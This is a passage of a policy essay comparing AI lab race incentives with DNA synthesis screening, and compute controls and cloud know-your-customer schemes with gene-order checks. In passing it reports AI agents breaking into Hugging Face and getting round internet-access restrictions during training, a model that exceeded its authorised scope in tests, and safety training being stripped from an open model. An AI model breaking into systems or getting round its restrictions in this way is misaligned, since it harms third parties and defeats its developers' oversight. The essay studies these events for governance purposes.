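| Lab delays, rivals release and take 30 of revenue | 2 | 0 | 6 | −4 |

The loss can be much larger in a fast-growing market. If the customers who left never came back, and would have tripled their spending the next year, the lab would lose 90 of revenue and 18 of profit that year.

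That only 10 of the lab's revenue depends on caution is a guess, but there are reasons to think the figure is lower than for DNA. Maurer's theory applies only when buyers are large compared with their suppliers. Frontier labs do have high fixed costs, but they are few and very large, and many of their customers want the strongest model they can get. A bank will insist that a model keep its data private and follow instructions, but it has less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. AstraZeneca had more reason to care who else its suppliers sold to, because an attack with synthetic DNA could have led to rules that crippled its own research.

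Fear of an accident can still change the lab's decision. If the delay cut the chance of an accident that would cost the lab 100 by four percentage points, it would save another 4 on average, and the lab would break even. But if the accident also did 1,000 of damage to other people, and nobody could make the lab compensate them, that damage would not affect its decision. Similarly, in Engelhardt and Maurer's model of companies that sell products open to misuse, the fear that a disaster will bring excessive regulation is never an adequate substitute for making companies pay for all the harm.

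### A simple model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much safety competing AI developers would choose if each cared mainly about winning. Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

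A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the other team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is also about what it could then expect to gain. It will do this if

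*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, it would choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60 percent. Cutting the lead to 0.1 would raise that chance to 80 percent, while keeping the lead at 0.2 and cutting enmity to 0.25 would lower it to 20 percent.

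More teams can make the race more dangerous, and so can more information. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some small maximum *m*. The gap between two teams then averages *m*/3, so the winner's safety averages *m*/(3*e*) when the teams can see each other's capabilities. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of *m*/(2*e*), which is higher. This seems to count against the proposals for a coordinated slowdown, since labs would have to show one another how far they had got. But teams in the model can't make agreements, and real labs would need that openness to check that others were keeping one.

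The model also has only one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once, whereas real labs share a market, release one AI system after another and can change course after an accident. Safety work doesn't always slow labs down either, because customers also want a reliable product. The model is most useful for showing that a team may take a risk it dislikes because it expects another team to take it first, and that this is most likely when the lead is small.

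### How strong the pressure is

AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). By comparison, AEI puts the entire US market for DNA synthesis at $1.6 billion in 2024. These figures show that an AI lab has a lot to lose by falling behind, but they don't show that any lab has cut corners to avoid it. Rapid growth might make a short delay easier to afford.

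A change in Anthropic's rules is more direct evidence. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had voluntarily promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and needed nobody's permission to do so. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, a team can put safety first when it is well ahead but not when it is level with its rivals.

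### Were the 2026 pauses costly?

Within six months, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it was preparing for release, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

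These pauses seem to have cost the companies little. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after resuming the large training run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it published its post. Neither company had stopped selling existing models or halted all research. The pauses may have delayed later models, but customers would hardly have noticed.

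In September OpenAI went further, saying it would pause most remaining training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved outside tools, after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that work would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, and that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

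The shelved release is the best evidence that a lab will give up something valuable, because OpenAI held back a product while its competitors kept launching theirs. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company that gave it access to its own files might be the first one harmed. Holding it back therefore served OpenAI's commercial interest as well as the public's. This makes the decision weaker evidence of what a lab would do with a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

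These decisions were voluntary in the sense that no law required them, but OpenAI could hardly have carried on as before. Its agents had already attacked other companies, and a second break-in during the same kind of training would have been much harder to excuse. By late September a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several labs, as Axios reported. OpenAI acted after the scandal had begun, whereas the DNA companies had worried about scandal and regulation before anyone misused their products.

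Investors don't appear to have been put off. On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Investors may not have agreed to those terms, but the attempt doesn't suggest that OpenAI expected caution to ruin it.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model may have been a bigger sacrifice, because starting training late is likely to delay everything after it. But Karpf judged that Anthropic was ahead, and the race model predicts that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety. A lab in second or third place that chose to wait six weeks would be better evidence against the model.

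## DNA synthesis and computing power as physical points of control

A supplier can sometimes stop a customer who would not stop voluntarily. Even if a lab is determined to train a model to keep up with its rivals, the owner of the chips can refuse to rent them, just as a DNA company can refuse an order.

An input is a good chokepoint if it meets five conditions. The dangerous activity requires it, and people can't easily replace it. Someone can see what customers are using it for, and can refuse them access. It also has few suppliers, so a rule that binds a handful of companies covers most of the market.

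Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for compute as a point of control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that frontier models need enormous amounts of compute and that, unlike data, algorithms or talent, it is easy to detect, withhold and measure. It also comes from a very concentrated supply chain. Because officials can count chips, they can write rules that apply only above a certain amount and exempt ordinary computer users.

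### Synthetic DNA

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes a similar case for DNA. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening and so is not a neutral judge, wrote the paper. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention against biological attacks, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

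Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, which is hard to replace. Amateurs can mix the standard broth for growing bacteria from ingredients sold online, but making gene-length DNA with few errors takes specialised chemistry and quality control. A company that receives a DNA order also learns who the customer is and which sequence they want, while a pipette supplier can infer almost nothing about a buyer's intentions from an order. However, screening software may be less able to recognise sequences designed by AI.

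DNA synthesis companies have no control over people who already have a live sample of a pathogen. IFP considers controls on collections of live pathogens comparably important, and the US registration system for dangerous organisms covers some of these collections.

The number of suppliers is the greatest weakness of DNA synthesis as a point of control. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, four times the 2010 figure, though the two counts may not have used the same definition. Up to five times as many companies make shorter pieces, which are harder to judge because each contains less information.

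Some customers may eventually not need a supplier, because benchtop synthesizers can print DNA in their own laboratories. Few laboratories have one so far, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says they are "not yet magic pathogen printers". But the machines are likely to become more common and make longer sequences, and IFP knows of nobody working full-time on securing them. Prices are also falling. DNA that cost one research team $300,000 in 2002 would cost less than $1,000 today, so more people can afford it.

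### Why 80 percent

ChinaTalk writes that a single poorly regulated company can become the loophole that defeats DNA synthesis screening for everyone. IFP disagrees, and estimates that screening would meaningfully reduce the risk if roughly 80 percent of providers did it.

The estimate comes partly from a model that IFP's authors built with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing biological misuse for over 25 years. The model follows a hypothetical malicious buyer. Fear or the police may stop the buyer before they place an order. Otherwise, the buyer can succeed by identifying a company that doesn't screen orders, by happening to pick one, or because a company's screening fails. A company that catches the order may report the buyer, who may then give up or try elsewhere.

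In this model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing. The benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50 or 60 percent. A simplified version with made-up figures shows why. Suppose that screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, that half of the buyers who are caught stop trying, and that the rest pick another company at random. The buyer's chance of eventually succeeding is then:

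| Share of companies that screen | Chance that the buyer succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Going from no screening to 20 percent lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, while going from 80 to 100 percent lowers it by 26. When most companies screen, a buyer who tries again is likely to run into another check.

The result also depends on buyers not knowing which companies screen. If half of buyers could identify a company that didn't and ordered from it, the overall chance of success at 80 percent coverage would rise from 44 to 72 percent. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen. That position is hard to reconcile with the American policy of November 2026, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know who those suppliers are. IFP prefers national laws that cover every provider, so that a buyer has to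 assume any company in the country may be screening.

IFP supports its argument with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. The example shows that uncertainty can deter people, but it fits the model poorly, because 2 percent coverage of DNA synthesis would give almost no protection. A professional thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a transmitter eventually, whereas someone who wants dangerous DNA may need to succeed only once.

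IFP describes 80 percent as a target and says there is nothing magical about the exact number. Its figure is a share of companies, while the IGSC's figure of about 80 percent is a share of capacity. A few large firms could hold that much capacity while dozens of small ones screened nothing.

Reaching the target depends heavily on China, which has 33 percent of gene-length providers by IFP's count and about 34 percent of DNA synthesis providers by ChinaTalk's. The United States has 25 percent and the European Union 11 percent. If only American and European companies had to screen, and all of them complied, 69 percent of companies elsewhere would have to screen voluntarily to reach 80 percent overall. If China also required screening, 35 percent of the remaining companies would have to do so voluntarily. China has no such requirement yet, but two of its biggest providers, BGI and GenScript,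 belong to the IGSC.

### From chip design to data centre

The compute supply chain is much narrower at several points. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and has about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip production, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes those machines.

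TSMC then joins the processor to its memory in a step called advanced packaging. It sets the processor beside stacks of fast memory on a thin layer of silicon, which carries short, dense connections between them. Epoch AI explains that ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. In 2025 the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. An inspector who wanted to count AI chips would therefore do better to watch the packaging lines than the processor lines, where most of the output goes into other products.

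Finished chips go mainly to large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Facilities on this scale are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's end-of-2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

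The supply chain for compute is more concentrated than the one for nuclear weapons equipment. Sastry and colleagues note that some steps in making chips depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on one international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Training an AI model and serving customers look alike from outside a data centre, so officials would need reports from the owner, and those reports could expose trade secrets and private information. A DNA company learns more from an order because the sequence describes the product.

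Compute providers' power to refuse customers is also limited. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, which could turn them away. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so a rule that relied on compute providers to check their customers would leave both companies checking themselves. A government can act before chips reach any lab, as the United States does with export controls.

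Before weighing compute against DNA, it helps to separate the compute that trains a model from the compute that runs it afterwards, which engineers call inference:

| Test | Gene synthesis | Compute for training a frontier model | Compute for running a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity needs it | Yes, unless someone already has a living sample | Yes, once for each model | Yes, but a few chips may be enough |
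| Hard to replace | Yes for gene-length DNA, though benchtop machines are improving | Yes, though the amount needed falls every year | Not for small uses |
| Use is visible | Yes, the order shows the sequence and the customer | Partly: size and location, but not purpose | Rarely, except at large scale |
| Access can be refused | Yes, for each order | Yes, except where a lab owns its chips | Rarely once the weights are public |
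| Few suppliers | About 200 companies | One or a few at several steps | Many owners of suitable chips |

Training compute has fewer suppliers than DNA synthesis, which clearly makes it the better chokepoint in that respect. DNA synthesis offers better visibility. It also has an advantage that grows over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI models with less compute.

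### The same ability from fewer chips

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Over the same period, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this yearly factor ranging from three to 60. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI development.

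These estimates differ enough to change the policy. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement halves every year, training an equally capable model in three years will take 12,500 chips. If it falls by a factor of six each year, training will take about 460, and if it falls by a factor of 60, a single chip will be more than enough. A government could plan around a yearly halving, but a sixtyfold yearly drop would soon make it impossible to control training through chips.

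The rate at which models improve without more training compute has been difficult to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that used similar amounts of training compute and estimates how much more capable they became each year. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on the study's own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that developers with little compute gain less from better algorithms. It finds that most of the measured progress in language models came from the switch to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but in very small training runs, of around 10^16 calculations, the gain may have been only 20-fold.

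If that pattern holds at larger scales, small groups will have more trouble catching up than the headline figures imply. But this is only limited reassurance. The largest training runs now exceed 10^26 calculations, ten billion times more than those small ones, and a group with a thousand hidden chips would be far closer to the top of that range than to the bottom.

Sastry and colleagues argue that better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so the most capable model at any moment will probably still come from one of a few developers that officials can identify. Restricting compute therefore remains a good way to control the newest models. It works less well if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, because more groups can reach that level every year. Controls on compute would then provide time to prepare defences.

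Developers may also learn to spread training across many small data centres, each too small for a rule to cover. Frontier labs and smaller groups are publishing research on how to do this efficiently. Barnett suggests lowering the size threshold as one response, but that would mean monitoring many more sites.

### Copies of a finished model

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which someone could send abroad in a few hours over a fast connection. Even a company that wants to delete a dangerous model can't prove that it has deleted every copy, because training normally leaves many saved copies on different machines. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

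People who download a model's open weights can run it on their own chips, where no cloud company can refuse them service, and can change how it behaves. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models with a single chip and $200.

Since January 2026, open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a broad index of abilities, according to Epoch AI, whose earlier figure was three months. The gap is somewhat wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. If these gaps persist, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be in a downloadable open model within about half a year, unless the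 developers of open models decide to withhold it.

In October the leading open model for hacking came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure understates their resources, because they can rent chips abroad and learn from the answers of stronger models. Still, developers seem able to stay within months of the frontier with a small share of the world's chips, which makes a limit on chips less effective than the concentrated supply chain suggests.

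Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium, since both turn a scarce material into something powerful through a long and expensive process. They note that the comparison fails for theft, because someone who steals a nuclear weapon's design still has to obtain the enriched uranium, while someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training.

As a point of control, DNA is more like uranium than computing power is. A genome on a computer is only information until someone synthesizes the DNA, and a synthesis company can refuse to do that. Anyone with a new design has to order more DNA, so a company that misses one dangerous order can still stop the next. A compute provider that fails to stop a dangerous training run may get no second chance, because once the model's weights get out, others can use them without repeating the run.

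Living things also copy themselves, so the difference is not absolute. A person who already has a microbe can grow more of it without a DNA company, so synthesis is a chokepoint only for people who start from a sequence. But microbes are still much harder to copy and move than model weights, because someone has to grow, store and transport each copy. Many countries also restrict who may hold the most dangerous microbes.

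### When running a model takes many chips

Advocates of compute controls can reply that a copied model is not much use without chips to run it. Answering one person's questions takes very few chips, but many of the things people fear from AI involve large numbers of agents, or copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. These agents might attack thousands of computer systems at once or do the work of a whole research laboratory. Some models also perform better when they spend longer on each problem, which takes more compute.

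This is a reasonable point, and the labs' spending supports it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training. So a company can need as much compute to run its models for the public as to develop them.

A chokepoint on running models gives more protection against large numbers of agents than against small ones. Suppose that eight chips can run one copy of a model and that each copy can handle 50 agents at a time. A thousand agents would need 160 chips, which a medium-sized company might rent without attracting attention. A million agents would need 160,000 chips, more than it takes to train many frontier models, and a cloud provider would almost certainly notice. The chokepoint could therefore limit attempts to automate research on a huge scale, but it would not stop a small group from using a stolen model to plan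 one attack.

Governments would also have to watch far more companies than just the frontier labs. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the leading labs together probably used less than half. Thousands of other customers own or use the rest, and any of them could run a copied model on chips they already have. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, so he wants governments to start tracking them before many more are spread among many owners.

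## Customer checks for DNA orders as a template for cloud computing

A company that rents out chips can refuse customers, but it needs a way to decide which ones. DNA companies have had a shared procedure for this since 2009. Proposals for cloud companies closely resemble it, although the idea for them came from banks.

### A DNA order, step by step

Suppose a university researcher orders a gene. The company first checks her identity. It asks for her name, institution and delivery address, compares them with government lists of people and organisations it may not supply, and looks for evidence that the institution is real and that she works there.

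Software then compares her sequence with databases of known genes. Different stretches of DNA can code for the same protein, so good software also compares the proteins the order would produce. Most orders resemble nothing dangerous, so the company can start making them.

When the software finds a match with a listed pathogen or toxin, an expert reviews it. Many matches are no cause for concern, because dangerous microbes share many genes for basic functions with harmless relatives. If the match is a real concern, the company has to find out why the customer wants the gene. Staff may ask the customer to describe the project, or contact the biosafety officers at the customer's university. Someone who works on vaccines can usually explain the order easily.

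The company then fills or refuses the order. Either way, it keeps a record so investigators can later trace who ordered what, and it reports suspicious customers to the police.

DNA providers check both what a customer orders and who the customer is. An order for a gene from a dangerous virus is ordinary from a virologist but alarming from someone who can't name an employer.

### The proposal for compute

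Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar procedure for computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, in which the US government would require compute providers to check their largest customers. Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

The scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured as the total number of calculations a customer buys. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into calculations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and revising the threshold as training became more efficient. A provider would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and then 80 percent of the threshold. If the customer reached 100 percent without passing the checks,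 the provider would cut off access.

To verify a corporate customer, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check these against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for.

The provider would then monitor how the customer used the chips. It would ask further questions if the customer had said it would only run finished models but its use looked like training, or if the contract grew well beyond the stated project.

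Providers would report customers who fit a high-risk profile that the government defines. Egan and Heim's examples include customers that are under US trade restrictions, have close ties to a country of concern, have money from an unclear source, or request far more compute than today's best models need. The government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can switch off an account at any time, while a seller can't take back an exported chip.

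| Step | DNA order | Compute scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the check | Every order | Use that approaches the threshold |
| Identity | Customer and institution | Company, directors and owners |
| What the supplier examines | The sequence itself | Amount and pattern of use |
| Follow-up | Expert review, questions about the project | Questions about purpose and changes in use |
| Decision | Fill or refuse one order | Continue, pause or end access |
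| Report | Suspicious customers, to the police | High-risk customers, to the government |

Egan and Heim modelled their compute scheme on banking. They mention biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI, but not gene synthesis or its screening. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a later study that both of them worked on, compares compute providers with airlines, telephone companies and banks, which already keep records or verify identities for governments. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came closer to pairing DNA with compute, since it called for both DNA screening and identity checks on foreign cloud customers, though in separate sections and under different agencies. The resemblance between the two procedures may still be useful, but it is not evidence that the designers of the compute scheme learned from biology.

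Egan and Heim learned from banking what happens when a legal duty isn't enforced, which the DNA companies' record could not show. According to them, American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive. Full compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, though a compute scheme would have very few customers to check compared with the millions that banks have.

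### Ten bad orders in a million

The number of customers matters because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 10 of every million DNA orders are malicious, and that screening flags 99 percent of malicious orders and 1 percent of legitimate ones. Among a million orders, it will flag about 10 malicious ones and 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged order in a thousand is malicious.

This is why DNA companies can't refuse every order the software flags. They would lose 10,000 legitimate orders, many of them for medical research, to stop 10 malicious ones. Suppose instead that staff review every flagged order, clear 99 percent of the legitimate ones and refuse 95 percent of the malicious ones. They would refuse about 100 legitimate orders and 9 malicious ones, so roughly one refusal in twelve would be justified. At the €100 per flagged order that RAND assumed for Europe, the reviews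 would cost about €1 million, or a little over €100,000 for each malicious order stopped.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Blue Heron's staff found no malicious customers behind the orders they followed up. If one order in 100,000 is malicious, a company that fills 10,000 orders has about a 90 percent chance of receiving none. Going years without catching a malicious customer is therefore weak evidence of whether a company's screening works.

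Very few customers rent enough compute to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models at first. The table applies the same test, with 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate, to three invented populations:

| Who the supplier checks | Number | Malicious | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
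| DNA orders | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Customers who rent frontier-scale compute | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Compute customers above a much lower threshold | 50,000 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

With 50 customers, officials would hardly need a statistical test, because they could investigate each one. An investigation that cost $100,000 would add 0.2 percent to the price of a $50 million training run. In this respect, a compute scheme would be easier to run than DNA screening.

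That advantage would shrink if the threshold had to fall. As researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, a government that wants to keep watching for a particular dangerous ability has to check smaller and smaller customers. The third row shows how quickly false alarms return. Egan and Heim expected a wide gap between ordinary customers and frontier developers, with few customers close to the threshold, but that benefit would be lost if the threshold fell to the level of ordinary customers' use.

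### What a cloud company can't see

A cloud company sees much less of a customer's work than a DNA company does. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and measure how much compute each job uses, mostly from information they already have. But without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't find out what data a model is learning from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware protections to keep even the provider from seeing that code and data.

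More access would only partly solve the problem. DNA screening compares orders with pathogens that scientists have already studied, and there is no equivalent list for AI models that don't exist yet. Code for training a harmless model may look almost the same as code for training a dangerous one, and the developer may not know which it has until after training. A compute check therefore resembles customer screening without sequence screening.

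Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove specific facts about a training run without revealing the rest. A lab might prove that it had run a required test, for example. This would give a provider something to verify, but somebody would first have to decide which tests matter.

Customers can also split their use among several cloud companies. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers have long broken up their deposits to stay below that amount. With the warning levels that Egan and Heim suggest, a developer could use 40 percent of the threshold at each of three cloud companies, reach 120 percent in total and set off no warning. DNA companies have the same problem when a customer uses several suppliers.

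Splitting an order among providers to avoid checks is harder in AI for now, because developers prefer to train on one large cluster of chips with fast connections. Egan and Heim point out that an order of that size usually involves negotiations with a sales team. If training across scattered sites improves, providers will need to share information about their customers. Competition law may restrict that, though US authorities have said that companies can generally share information about cyber threats. Egan and Heim also suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

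### When the customer is well known

Some labs train on chips they own, so no supplier checks them. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use of compute as a sale, so that no company could avoid the rules by being its own customer. Egan and Heim thought this would probably require new presidential authority. The rule would at least give the government records of large training runs, even though the lab would be checking itself.

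Cloud companies that rent data centres to AI labs have a different conflict of interest. Microsoft has partnered with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have partnered with Anthropic. A cloud company that cut off a leading lab would lose one of its biggest customers and perhaps much of the value of its investment in that lab.

Customer checks are also designed to find people who are hiding something, but the greatest danger from frontier AI may come from a company whose identity nobody doubts. OpenAI could have passed any identity check in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because its directors, address and purpose were public. Egan and Heim list only one warning sign that might pick out an established American lab, a request for unusually large amounts of compute, and the leading labs make such requests routinely.

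Egan and Heim have a partial answer. If Congress made safety practices mandatory, a cloud company could ask for confirmation that an AI lab had adopted them before renting chips to it. The company wouldn't need to judge the model itself, just as a supplier of dangerous microbes can ask for a laboratory's registration without inspecting the laboratory. I find no equivalent check on a reputable customer's whole research programme in the DNA companies' voluntary protocol.

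A cloud company in that position would be enforcing a safety law, and its checks could be no better than the law behind them.

### The 2024 proposal and the privacy objection

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers could rent American servers. President Biden's 2023 order extended the mandate to the training of powerful AI models. Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) describes the rule that Commerce proposed on 29 January 2024 to carry out both orders.

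The draft rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies, titled *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), lists the information they would have to collect: names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet addresses from which customers used their accounts. Providers would have to keep these records for two years after an account closed or was last used. They would also have to tell the government when foreign customers trained highly capable models.

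The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the rule had "fatal flaws." It said the rule would harm users around the world who value the privacy and security of sensitive information, and would ultimately damage US national security.

Egan and Heim reply to such worries that a check can be narrow. Their scheme would affect a few very large customers, who already give similar information to their banks, and the provider would not look at code or data. This argument defends their own scheme well but the 2024 proposal poorly, because the proposal set no minimum size for identity checks and covered even free trials. It exempted American customers, but a provider would have had to ask every customer enough questions to establish who was American. The draft did require companies to protect the records, for instance by encryption, and to limit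 who could see them.

DNA customers give up more privacy than cloud customers in one respect, because the supplier has to read their whole design to make it. A cloud provider can supply computing power without seeing the customer's work, so requiring customers to show that work would take away privacy they now have.

AGORA's copy of the rule, collected in March 2025, describes it as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version as of December 2026.

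### Remote access to chips

Congress and Commerce have since focused on Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries. Wise (2026) explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* that Commerce doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, so its restrictions on shipping a chip don't automatically stop a foreign company from using the chip over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for such access and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

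The Senate had not passed the act by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act, into the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. The package still had to pass Congress, so neither bill was law.

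Commerce had meanwhile used its existing power over chip exports to issue an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will support a data centre providing large amounts of compute to companies based in Macau or in certain restricted countries. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule covers companies in 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

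The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips can calculate. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would take about ten years to do a training run of 10^26 calculations, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier. The rule also partly solves the problem of split use, because Commerce can add up the capacity of linked data centres.

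If a foreign data centre can't or won't explain who is using its chips, the exporter is presumed to have known of any forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt first. This goes further than an identity check, because the exporter has to ask about its customer's customers. A DNA company has a similar difficulty when it sells to a reseller.

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, suggests that a supplier can know a customer's name without knowing where the chips or the computing will end up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. The US Commerce Department put it under trade restrictions on 23 November.

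Nvidia has begun adding checks of its own. It has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, ABP Live reports, citing CNBC. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track where its chips are, according to Eastland. Nvidia took these steps while Congress was preparing tougher laws, which fits Loke's account of why companies regulate themselves. But both the new rule and Nvidia's checks are based mainly on the customer's country, and neither limits what an American lab may train.

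### Identity checks by the labs

The DNA screening procedure suits an AI lab screening its users better than a cloud company screening the lab. The lab can read a request before its model answers, much as a DNA company reads a sequence, and can refuse one request without closing the account. It can also ask who the user is before giving access to a risky capability.

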